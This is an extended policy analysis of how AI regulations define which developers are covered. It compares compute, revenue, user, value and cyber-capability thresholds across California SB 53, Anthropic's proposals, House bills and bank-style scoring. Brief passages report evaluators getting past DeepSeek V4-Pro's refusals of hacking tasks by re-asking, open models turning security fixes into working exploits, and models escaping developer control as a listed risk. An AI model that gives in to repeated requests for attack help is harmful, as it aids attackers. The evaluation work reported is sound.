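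| Rule | Dangerous developers covered | Dangerous developers missed | Harmless developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Revenue only | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Compute and revenue | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Compute or revenue | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The last row includes developers that meet both tests only once, so it covers 5 + 4 − 3 = 6 dangerous developers and 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 harmless ones. An "and" rule can never cover more developers than the narrower test alone, and an "or" rule can never cover fewer than the broader test alone.

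The best rule depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous developer compared with burdening a harmless one. If the two errors are equally bad, "and" ties with the revenue test at 5 errors, and the other two rules make 6. If a miss is twice as bad, it counts as two errors, and the totals are 8 for "and", 7 for either test alone and 6 for "or". "Or" is the best of the four rules whenever a miss is more than one and a half times as bad as an unnecessary burden.

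That ratio depends on the duty. Publishing a short report costs a harmless company little, so a legislature can require it of many developers. A yearly audit costs much more, so a law could set tiers. In the example, it could require reports from the 12 developers that meet either test and audits from the 5 that meet both. If reports cost $200,000 and the full set of duties costs $5 million, the six harmless developers would pay $10.8 million in total, instead of $30 million if they all had the full set. But three dangerous developers would only have to publish reports, and those reports would help only if the regulator could act on them.

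California's tiers are narrower because even the light duties apply only to developers that meet the compute test. In the example, only 10 developers would have any duties, and the dangerous developer with high revenue and little compute would not be one of them.

"Or" works in the example because the two tests miss different developers. If all four dangerous developers above the revenue threshold were also above the compute threshold, "or" would cover five dangerous developers, the same number as compute alone, and would still burden one more harmless company. A second test is most useful when it measures something the first does not track. Revenue and user numbers often rise together, so joining them with "or" may add few developers. A capability test could add more to a compute test because it can identify a strong model that a developer distilled with little compute.

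A cumulative test, which covers only developers that meet every criterion, is useful when it excludes harmless developers without excluding dangerous ones. For example, adding a compute test to a revenue test excludes supermarkets, as well as banks that license models instead of training their own.

The choice between "and" and "or" also affects how easily developers can evade the regulation. Under "or", a developer has to stay below every threshold to remain exempt. Under "and", it can choose whichever threshold is easiest to avoid, for example by delaying a contract or ending a training run slightly early. However, a vague test creates more uncertainty under "or", because a developer must be sure it fails every test to know it is exempt, whereas under "and" clearly failing one is enough.

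### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) nests "or" inside "and" in its Advanced AI Framework, a policy proposal from June. A developer is covered if it meets this condition:

more than 10^25 training FLOP **and** (more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue **or** more than $1 billion in yearly AI research and development)

The $500 million threshold would rise with inflation. The bracketed alternatives cover both a laboratory that spends heavily before it has customers and a developer that earns a lot from AI but spends less on research.

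At Heim and Koessler's prices, a 10^25 FLOP training run costs only about $7 million, so almost any company that meets one of the financial tests and trains its own general-purpose models will also meet the compute test. Whether a developer is covered therefore depends mostly on its finances, which makes the rule close to the company-level regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

The framework has a single tier with heavy duties. A covered developer would have to test for catastrophic risks, hire an independent evaluator, protect its whole development environment and publish a risk report at least every six months. A start-up with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, $200 million in revenue and $600 million in research spending would have none of these duties, although California would require basic reports from it.

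It is also unclear whether the rules would cover a large developer's small models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework, says the rules would apply only to models above 10^25 operations. But the framework itself says the risk report should cover every model the developer serves to outsiders, which would include a small, capable one like o1-mini.

Anthropic accepts that the computation needed for a dangerous model may fall and that a capability threshold may eventually make sense, but it does not specify how that threshold would combine with the others. If developers could meet the capability threshold instead of the compute test, the regulation would cover a rich developer whose only dangerous model took little computation to train. If they had to meet it in addition to the other thresholds, the regulation would cover fewer developers. Neither version would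 cover a small company with a dangerous model, unless the capability threshold could also replace the financial test.

### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

A bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 8094, in March 2026. Alston & Bird explains that it would apply to companies that offer a foundation model with at least a billion parameters, if the model meets any of three tests:

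- it poses significant risks to security, civil rights or public health;
- it has more than 10 million monthly users or downloads;
- its training took more than 10^26 operations.

The bill has no financial test, so it would cover a start-up with a small but popular model. This is easier to justify than in Anthropic's framework because the bill's duties are lighter. The Federal Trade Commission would write rules requiring companies to disclose, among other things, where their training data came from, the model's known limitations, how they evaluated it, and how much computing power they used.

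The risk test is vague, and joining it with "or" to two clear tests, user numbers and training compute, leaves many companies unsure whether they are covered. For example, a small model that sorts job applications might pose a significant risk to civil rights, and its developer could not rule this out by checking those two figures.

Fully open-source models are exempt, even if they meet all three tests. Outsiders can examine these models, but that may not reveal how the developer tested them or what risks the developer found. Because of this exemption, counting downloads would matter mainly for models that people can download but that do not qualify as fully open-source. Repeated automated downloads could also inflate the count.

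### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, combines tiers with cumulative tests. The table follows the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bill. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Tests | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports for new or substantially modified frontier models; incident reports |
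| Large frontier developer | Same, plus more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, reports on catastrophic risk |
| Very large frontier developer | Same, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

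The revenue test in the middle tier does little to protect small companies, because a developer that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years is not small. The revenue threshold is also low, at $50 million over the same period, or about $17 million a year. Removing the revenue test would extend the middle tier to laboratories without a product, and the $1 billion spending test would still protect start-ups.

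The top tier's tests can also put similar companies in different tiers. A laboratory that earned $6 billion and spent $9 billion over three years would stay in the middle tier, while one that earned $7 billion and spent $10 billion would move up. Because a company must meet all the tests, strong sales cannot make up for spending slightly below the threshold.

The US House of Representatives version of the bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or is controlled in that way. California's definition also includes direct control. Read literally, the federal bill would not treat a parent company that directly owns a laboratory as its affiliate, so the parent's revenue and spending would not count. A court might reject this reading as contrary to the bill's purpose, but adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would avoid the argument.

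The government's strongest power under the bill applies to frontier developers of any financial size. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's model after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This makes sense, because a finding about the model itself is better evidence of danger than the developer's finances. However, the model must still meet the compute threshold, so the Secretary could not use this power on a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

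The next table applies the three proposals to five invented companies, assuming that each company's yearly figures have been the same for three years.

| Company | Anthropic's framework | Transparency Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer with $40 billion in revenue, $50 million of it from AI, and a little-used model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations | Exempt | Covered only if the model poses a significant risk | Exempt |
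| App company with $600 million in AI revenue, using another developer's model | Exempt | Possibly covered | Exempt |
| Laboratory with $2 billion in revenue, $3 billion in research spending and a public model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered | Middle tier |
| Laboratory with no product, $1.5 billion in research spending and a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Probably exempt, as it offers no model | Lowest tier |
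| Start-up with $30 million in revenue, 15 million users and its own model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |

The app company's position under the Transparency Act is uncertain because the bill covers companies that provide services from a foundation model, and its tests apply to the model regardless of who trained it. The bill has separate, lighter requirements for products built on a covered model, such as linking to the original developer's disclosures.

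### Anthropic's draft bill and David Sacks's objection

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists the bill's main duties: covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports, and have outside evaluators review them regularly.

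David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom President Trump chose in 2024 as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, objected to the bill's coverage threshold of 10^25 operations. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

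The objection is much stronger if the draft dropped the June framework's financial test, which would exempt a start-up until it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on research. Well-funded start-ups can already afford to train a model above 10^25 operations, and the cost is falling.

The draft probably keeps the financial test, but public accounts do not confirm this. Anthropic told Reuters that the draft represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, says that the draft closely matches the framework. But other critics quoted there found the draft weaker than the framework in several places, and Baker Botts describes the financial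 test as part of the framework without saying that it is in the draft.

Anthropic's published response did not address the objection or mention start-ups. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, answered what he called the four main criticisms, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces. They concerned overriding state laws, the power to block models, the level of harm needed to use that power, and whether Anthropic had learned enough from the summer's incidents.

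Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had defended the company on this point before the draft existed. He wrote that it supported the $500 million exemption in California's SB 53 to protect start-ups. This is evidence of the company's general position but does not show what the draft says.

Even with the financial test, Sacks's concern is reasonable in the long term. If AI becomes part of nearly every software product, software companies might have to count most of their sales as AI revenue, and hundreds of ordinary companies could pass $500 million. They would still be exempt if they only licensed models, but training a model above 10^25 operations will be cheap for companies of that size. The framework proposed reviewing the criteria yearly to deal with such changes, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI says the draft gives almost no rulemaking power, so the government may be unable to raise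 the thresholds without a new act of Congress. Still, these would be large businesses, and "most of Silicon Valley" exaggerates how many would train their own general-purpose models.

Safety advocates, by contrast, criticised the draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves. The draft would also make it hard to block a dangerous model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, a model could be blocked only if the risk is foreseeable and imminent, the possible harm is as great as in California's definition of catastrophic risk, and the risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

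This rule is also cumulative, so each added condition narrows it. Suppose the Commerce Department could prove each of four conditions (that the risk is foreseeable, imminent, large enough and of a listed kind) in 80% of the cases where a model was dangerous. If the conditions were independent, it could prove all four in only 41% of those cases (0.8^4). In practice the conditions often occur together, so the figure would be higher, but no more than 80%.

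The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, which would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could directly issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Cimino defended the use of a court because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but he agreed that the standard should not be so high that the government can never use that power. Anthropic has promised to revise only the wording on state laws.

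### A separate criterion for each duty

Dean Ball's draft statute gives each duty its own criterion, whereas joining tests with "and" or "or" assumes that the same developers should have every duty. Under the draft, a developer must publish a *model behaviour specification* if it has at least 25 million monthly users and minors may foreseeably use its products. The specification explains the rules a model should follow, which of them users cannot override, and how the developer protects children. A developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk if it has spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous 36 months.

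Suppose one company runs a companion chatbot with 40 million users and spends $30 million a year on research, while a laboratory with no public product spends $1 billion a year.

| Rule | Companion chatbot company | Laboratory without a product |
|---|---|---|
| Users and research spending, for both duties | No duties | No duties |
| Users or research spending, for both duties | Behaviour rules and catastrophic-risk plan | Behaviour rules and catastrophic-risk plan |
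| Ball's draft | Behaviour rules | Catastrophic-risk plan |

Covering only developers that meet both criteria exempts both companies from useful duties. Covering developers that meet either criterion makes the chatbot company plan for catastrophes its small model could not cause, and makes the laboratory explain how a product it does not offer treats children. Ball's approach gives each company only the duty that fits its risk. A developer like OpenAI, with many users and high research spending, would have both duties.

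The draft has no compute threshold. It counts only spending on frontier AI research, which it defines as work aimed at systems with abilities comparable to or beyond typical human cognition across a wide range of intellectual tasks. This excludes a retailer's spending on sales forecasting without requiring a count of training operations. However, a developer could dispute the aim of its research more easily than a count of operations.

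Ball's spending test also applies late. A newly covered developer would have 120 days to publish its plan, counted from when its audited accounts first show that it has passed $1 billion. If a developer passes that amount in March 2027 and its audited accounts for the year appear in March 2028, it would have until July 2028, about sixteen months after passing the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's monthly calculation would usually apply much sooner.

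If a law gave each of its eight duties a separate criterion, it might need eight measurements, and a company could have to argue with the regulator about several of them. Large developers could manage this, but a growing company would have to watch many thresholds at once. Using two or three criteria, each for a group of related duties, would keep most of the benefit of separate criteria. Separate criteria also limit the gain from evasion, because a developer that keeps its user count artificially low avoids only the duties that depend on that count.

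### Scoring, as regulators do for banks

The best-known scoring system identifies globally important banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and financial regulators, designed it after the 2008 financial crisis to estimate how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world's financial system. The current version, from 2018, uses thirteen indicators in five categories, each weighted 20%.

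| Category | Indicators and weights |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on foreign customers (10%); foreign liabilities (10%) |
| Links to other financial firms | Assets held with them, liabilities to them, and the bank's own outstanding securities (6.67% each) |
| Services that are hard to replace | Payments (6.67%); assets held in custody for clients (6.67%); underwriting (3.33%); trading volume (3.33%) |
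| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives, assets without market prices, and securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) |

For each indicator, regulators divide the bank's amount by the total for a worldwide sample of large banks. They then take the weighted average of these shares and express it in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. Suppose a bank has 2% of the sample's total in size, 2.5% in cross-border activity, 1.5% in links, 1% in services and 3% in complexity. Its average is 2%, or 200 basis points.

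A bank that scores at least 130 points counts as globally important and must hold extra capital to absorb losses. The requirement starts at 1% of the bank's assets, weighted by risk, and rises in steps with its score. The bank in the example must hold the extra 1%, and at 230 points it would have to hold 1.5%.

With a score, a regulation can cover a company that is large in several ways without being the largest in any of them. Under separate thresholds, a developer at 95% of every threshold is exempt even if passing one would be enough for coverage, while a developer that barely passes one is covered. The steps also reduce the reward for evasion, since a bank that lowers its score slightly usually avoids only a small part of its extra capital requirement. Some reward remains, and in 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year because some banks were reducing their activity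 shortly before the reporting date.

Averaging can give a developer a low overall score even when it scores dangerously high on one indicator. The next table shows scores for two invented AI developers on four equally weighted indicators.

| Indicator | Company with a popular app | Laboratory with a restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all users | 12% | 0% |
| Share of business customers | 8% | 1% |
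| Share of research spending | 1% | 5% |
| Share of training compute | 1% | 6% |
| **Score** | **550 points** | **300 points** |

The app company gets the higher score, although the laboratory's model may be much more useful to someone building a weapon. The ranking is reasonable if the purpose is to find developers whose failure would disrupt many people and businesses. For catastrophic misuse, it could be backwards, and a legislature would need a separate score with different indicators.

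Copying the bank method would also require much better data. Large banks, including many whose scores are too low to require extra capital, report their indicators using common definitions. AI developers would have to do the same for users, spending and compute, because nobody can calculate a company's share without knowing the total. Missing data from some countries would distort the results. If laboratories with a fifth of the world's training compute refused to report, a developer with a true share of 4% would appear to have 5%.

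Capability does not fit into a formula based on developers' shares. Two models that can each complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks are not equivalent to one that can complete 80%, so adding up scores to find a developer's share makes no sense. Shares also hide industry-wide growth, because they would stay the same if every developer's models became twice as good at hacking. A regulator would instead have to give points for reaching fixed levels of capability and find tests that the main developers accept.

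Combining the criteria into a single score would require choosing weights. The Basel Committee gave the five categories in its bank score equal weight as a matter of judgement, and there is even less evidence for choosing weights for AI, since few serious incidents have occurred. The committee also allows supervisors to designate a bank that scores below the threshold if they have good evidence that the indicators understate its importance. An AI law could include a similar exception that automatically covers any developer whose model shows a dangerous capability in testing, whatever the developer's total score.

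## Real developers tested against the rival rules

A lack of public data hampers simple thresholds as well as scoring systems. The table below applies five rules to ten companies, and almost half of its cells are "unknown". Among the less familiar companies, Mistral is a French developer, Xiaomi is a Chinese maker of phones and cars that also trains models, and Anysphere makes Cursor, a coding assistant that relies heavily on other developers' models.

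The first two rules are California's test for a large frontier developer and Anthropic's formula. The user rule follows the Digital Services Act (DSA) and covers a company if a service that includes its AI has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The value rule uses the Digital Markets Act's threshold of €75 billion (about $86 billion at $1.15 to the euro) and counts a parent company's value. The cyber rule covers a company if a government institute has found one of its models about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

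| Company | California's test | Anthropic's formula | 45 million EU users | €75 billion value | Cyber capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unknown: enough revenue, compute unconfirmed | Covered: GPT-5 estimated at 6.6 × 10^25; $10 billion in quarterly revenue | Covered: 159 million for ChatGPT search | Covered: $1.25 trillion | Covered: GPT-5.5 |
| Anthropic | Unknown: enough revenue, compute unconfirmed | Covered: Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated at 3.3 × 10^25; $33.2 billion in nine months | Unknown: EU users unconfirmed | Covered: about $1 trillion | Covered: Claude Mythos Preview |
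| Google | Unknown: enough revenue, compute unconfirmed | Unknown: enough spending, compute unconfirmed | Covered: Google Search | Covered: far above the threshold | Unknown: no comparable result |
| Meta | Unknown: enough revenue, compute unconfirmed | Covered: Llama 3 405B estimated at 3.8 × 10^25; large AI budget | Covered: Facebook and Instagram | Covered: far above the threshold | Unknown: no comparable result |
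| xAI | Covered: Grok 4 estimated at 5 × 10^26; parent's revenue counts | Covered: same estimate; large AI budget | Covered: X | Covered: parent worth $2.1 trillion in June 2026 | Unknown: no comparable result |
| Mistral | Unknown: compute and revenue unconfirmed | Unknown: compute and revenue unconfirmed | Unknown: EU users unconfirmed | Not covered: €11.7 billion in September 2025 | Unknown: no comparable result |
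| DeepSeek | Not covered: V3.2 estimated at 4% of the compute threshold | Unknown: V3.2 estimated at 42% of the threshold, V4-Pro unconfirmed | Unknown: EU users unconfirmed | Not covered: just over $50 billion | Not covered: V4-Pro tested below this level |
| Xiaomi | Unknown: enough revenue, compute unconfirmed | Unknown: compute and AI spending unconfirmed | Unknown: EU users unconfirmed | Covered: above €75 billion on average in 2025 | Unknown: no comparable result |
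| Safe Superintelligence | Not covered: no product to sell | Unknown: compute and spending unconfirmed | Not covered: no product | Not covered: reported $32 billion in April 2025 | Unknown: no released model to test |
| Anysphere | Unknown: its own compute unconfirmed | Unknown: its own compute unconfirmed | Not covered: the EU has far fewer than 45 million programmers | Covered through SpaceX; its own price was $60 billion | Unknown: no comparable result |

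The value column has no unknowns, but market value is the weakest of the five guides to danger. The cyber column, which is the most closely related to danger, has seven unknowns. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes Anthropic's formula as covering only a small number of developers. In the table, four developers are confirmed as covered by that formula and six are unknown.

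### Where the figures come from

OpenAI's finances are known mainly from press reports. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites an unnamed person for the $10 billion figure and says it was nearly three times the revenue a year earlier. That implies more than $3 billion in the third quarter of 2025, well above California's threshold for a whole year. The $1.25 trillion valuation comes from a funding round still in progress in November. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, which implies almost 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide. The EU figure is OpenAI's own count and covers only the search feature, as Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* explains.

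Anthropic's revenue is better documented because the company filed a prospectus before selling shares to the public. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, up 1,368% on a year earlier. Revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was therefore about $790 million, which also exceeds California's annual revenue threshold in a single quarter. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) calculates a value of up to $1.02 trillion from the proposed share price, and The Straits Times reports a target of $1.4 trillion, but the difference does not affect whether the rules cover Anthropic.

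The prospectus also shows why a threshold should not use profit. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but about $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge. The company had issued notes that convert into shares, and the charge reflected the rise in the notes' value as the company's own value rose. A profit test would have treated one of the world's richest AI developers as if it were short of money.

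The compute figures are the least reliable. Epoch AI labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "speculative" and those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2 "likely". It has no figure for Google's Gemini 3 Pro or Meta's Muse Spark. It earlier estimated 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, but its table now leaves that entry blank. Meta qualifies under Anthropic's formula only because of a model from 2024.

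OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are almost certainly above California's compute threshold. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, and Observer reports that Anthropic alone has commitments of $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. However, being able to afford such a run doesn't prove that a developer has done one.

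Test scores cannot replace missing figures for training compute. Grok 4 scores 147.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.5, but Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 used less than 1% as much training compute as Grok 4.

The main evidence for the cyber column comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish, and that Mythos Preview had already improved on earlier systems.

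### A capable open-weight developer with little revenue

DeepSeek and xAI are the clearest case of two rules giving different results. Their models scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index, yet California's test covers xAI and exempts DeepSeek. DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro may have used more compute than V3.2, but it would have needed about 24 times as much to reach California's threshold, though only 2.4 times as much to reach Anthropic's.

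Even then, DeepSeek would have to meet a financial test. It publishes its models for anyone to download, so its AI revenue may be small compared with its influence. California might still cover DeepSeek, because the state counts affiliates' revenue. If the founder controls both DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer, the fund's income counts too. Anthropic's formula counts only revenue from AI, so the fund's income would be left out.

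DeepSeek had no market valuation when it released R1. Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026) reports that it first raised money from investors in June 2026, at a valuation of over $50 billion. A regulator using a value test would have waited seventeen months for that figure, which would still have been too low for the test to cover DeepSeek.

The cyber rule also exempts DeepSeek, but only because of the threshold used in the table. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, DeepSeek's V4-Pro performs about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it does worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rule would therefore cover DeepSeek if the threshold were Opus 4.5's level on short tasks, but not if it were based on long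 attacks.

AISI puts the cost of a long simulated attack at about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, a Chinese model, so the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5 buys about 70 with V4-Pro. Extra attempts help when a model succeeds occasionally, but not when it lacks the ability altogether. A capability test that gives every model the same number of attempts will understate what a criminal can do with a cheap model.

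### A rich laboratory without a product

Safe Superintelligence is exempt under three of the five rules, and its status under the other two is unknown. Its last widely reported valuation is more than a year and a half old, so the "not covered" in the value column may be out of date.

Anthropic's formula is the only one of the five that could cover such a laboratory early, because a developer can meet it through research spending instead of revenue. For example, Cravath reports that Prometheus, Jeff Bezos's company, raised $12 billion at a $41 billion valuation to build software that designs and manufactures complex systems. That money would pay for about 170 training runs of 10^26 operations at Heim and Koessler's prices, but the company's valuation is less than half of what the value rule requires. If Prometheus spent a tenth of the money on AI research in one year and trained a model using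 more than 10^25 operations, Anthropic's formula would apply.

### A popular service built on other companies' models

Neither compute-based rule covers a company that only licenses models. Anysphere is harder to classify because it also trains some of its own models, using an unknown amount of compute.

In June 2026, SpaceX, which also owns xAI, agreed to buy Anysphere. Under California's definitions, SpaceX's revenue would count toward Anysphere's total, but the computation that xAI used for Grok 4 would not. The value rule, by contrast, would cover Anysphere as soon as the sale was complete, even though the sale would not make its coding assistant more dangerous.

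Of the five rules, the user rule suits this kind of company best. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* (2026) notes that the Commission looked at what ChatGPT does instead of what OpenAI calls it, and warns that other assistants with live web search could be treated the same way. A shopping assistant with 60 million EU users could therefore be covered even if a licensed model produced every answer.

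The same rule is a poor fit for a developer that sells mainly to businesses. According to Anthropic's prospectus, more than half of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, are among the customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. Many people may use Claude through those companies without being counted among Anthropic's own users. The rule has the opposite problem with Google, Meta and xAI, whose search engine and social networks would pass 45 million users even if they contained no AI.

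### A conglomerate with a weaker model

Xiaomi earns far more than $500 million a year from phones, cars and household appliances, so its status in California depends entirely on compute. Unlike DeepSeek, it also passes the value rule.

The evidence on hacking suggests the opposite. CAISI, the American testing body, judged that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably had the best cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, so Xiaomi's open models were probably weaker at the time. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A value rule would thus put heavy duties on Xiaomi, whose models were some way from the most dangerous, while exempting a specialist laboratory whose models might be closer.

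This is still the least worrying of the four disagreements, because a large conglomerate can pay for a risk assessment it did not need. Failing to cover DeepSeek or a well-funded secret laboratory could do much more harm.

### How long an omission matters

Exempting an open-weight developer does limited harm while its models are well behind the closed ones the law covers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

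AISI looked only at hacking and found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but on the long simulated attack it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and it warns against applying either result to abilities other than hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October estimate that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, lags by six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

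The true lag may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models* compares private benchmarks with public ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag nearly eight months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test on 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models.

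Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026. If open models lag by four to eight months, they would match those two between August and December. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps the two models made, so they could take longer.

Several coverage rules take longer than this lag to apply. OpenAI's additional duties under the DSA begin fifteen months after it reported enough users, and California's calendar-year revenue test can delay the heavier duties by almost a year. After the FRONTIER Act's first year in force, its 90-day deadline for a framework would be shorter than any of these estimates of the lag.

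The delay also matters more for open models. If a regulator notices six months late that it has missed a closed developer, it can still require the company to add safeguards or withdraw the service. It can do neither for copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, and the model's own safeguards may not hold. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

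Even the need for expensive hardware will not limit misuse for long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics processors matched frontier performance within a year. After that, users can run such models without renting a cloud company's machines, so the government has no cloud company to ask.

A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. In a report of October 29, 2026, Epoch AI describes using GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If a regulation exempts an open-weight developer, people are therefore exposed from the day its first dangerous model comes out, and ending the exemption later protects them only from later models. This is a strong reason to give such developers a lower threshold, or at least an earlier duty to test.

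### Enforcing the rules on developers abroad

The user rule has the best record against foreign companies. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission and Ireland's regulator will jointly supervise OpenAI's compliance, and that the Commission can investigate how ChatGPT and related systems work. Fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue, which would be about $3 billion at the sales rate reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The Commission had already fined AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site, €550 million in July, according to Search Engine Journal.

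That power depends on the company wanting to keep its business in Europe. A penalty set as a percentage of revenue also does little to deter a developer that gives its models away.

The value rule is about equally enforceable against a company with a large European service. The Commission has supervised ByteDance as a gatekeeper since 2023, even though most of its value came from China. The regulator can usually establish, at least roughly, what a foreign company is worth without the company's help. But a valuable laboratory with no customers in the EU would have little to lose by ignoring a European order.

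Anthropic's formula would be moderately enforceable if Congress adopted it. Anthropic wants penalties to increase with global revenue, and a federal court could keep a foreign company's service out of the American market. However, a regulator would first need the developer's compute and spending records to show that the law applied. The main duties also require the developer to cooperate by giving outside evaluators an unredacted risk report and access to its best models, and a company in Hangzhou could refuse both and still publish its weights.

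California's test is the hardest to enforce abroad. The state can sue companies that have staff, customers or property in California, which includes most of the American developers in the table. Against a Chinese laboratory with none of these, it would have to prove how much computation was done in a foreign data centre, win the case and then find a way to collect a penalty of at most $1 million per violation.

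The cyber rule is unusual because a government can often determine, without a developer's cooperation, whether the rule covers that developer. The British and American institutes tested Chinese open-weight models, and anyone else can download the same files. Acting on the result is much harder, because an order to domestic cloud companies would not affect private copies. The voluntary US cyber review does not address this problem, since it reportedly does not cover open-source models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

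For closed models, the developer's home government has by far the most power. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to stop giving foreign governments, companies and individuals access to Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, its most capable models. Cravath reports that Anthropic limited access on June 12, days after Fable's public release, and that the government lifted the restrictions on June 30. No European regulator could have acted on an American developer that quickly. During those weeks, a foreign institute that wanted to test the models against its own capability threshold might not have been able to use them.

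## Who applies the threshold and how it is updated

When the US government restricted Claude Fable and Claude Mythos in June 2026, it sent an order to one company rather than applying a coverage threshold. Most laws set a test in advance, and they differ in who applies it and how far a company can object.

| Method | Who decides | Example | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic number | The developer, by comparing its own figures with the law | California SB 53 | Dispute the calculation |
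| Presumption | The developer, then a regulator if the developer objects | EU AI Act, above 10^25 operations | Argue that its model is an exception |
| Designation | A regulator, using listed criteria | EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Ask for reassessment or go to court |
| Consent or individual order | The company itself, or officials dealing with one case | White House accord; the June order | Refuse to sign, or challenge the order in court |

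The Digital Markets Act also presumes that a company is covered if it meets the act's thresholds. The June executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency designate models that developers submit.

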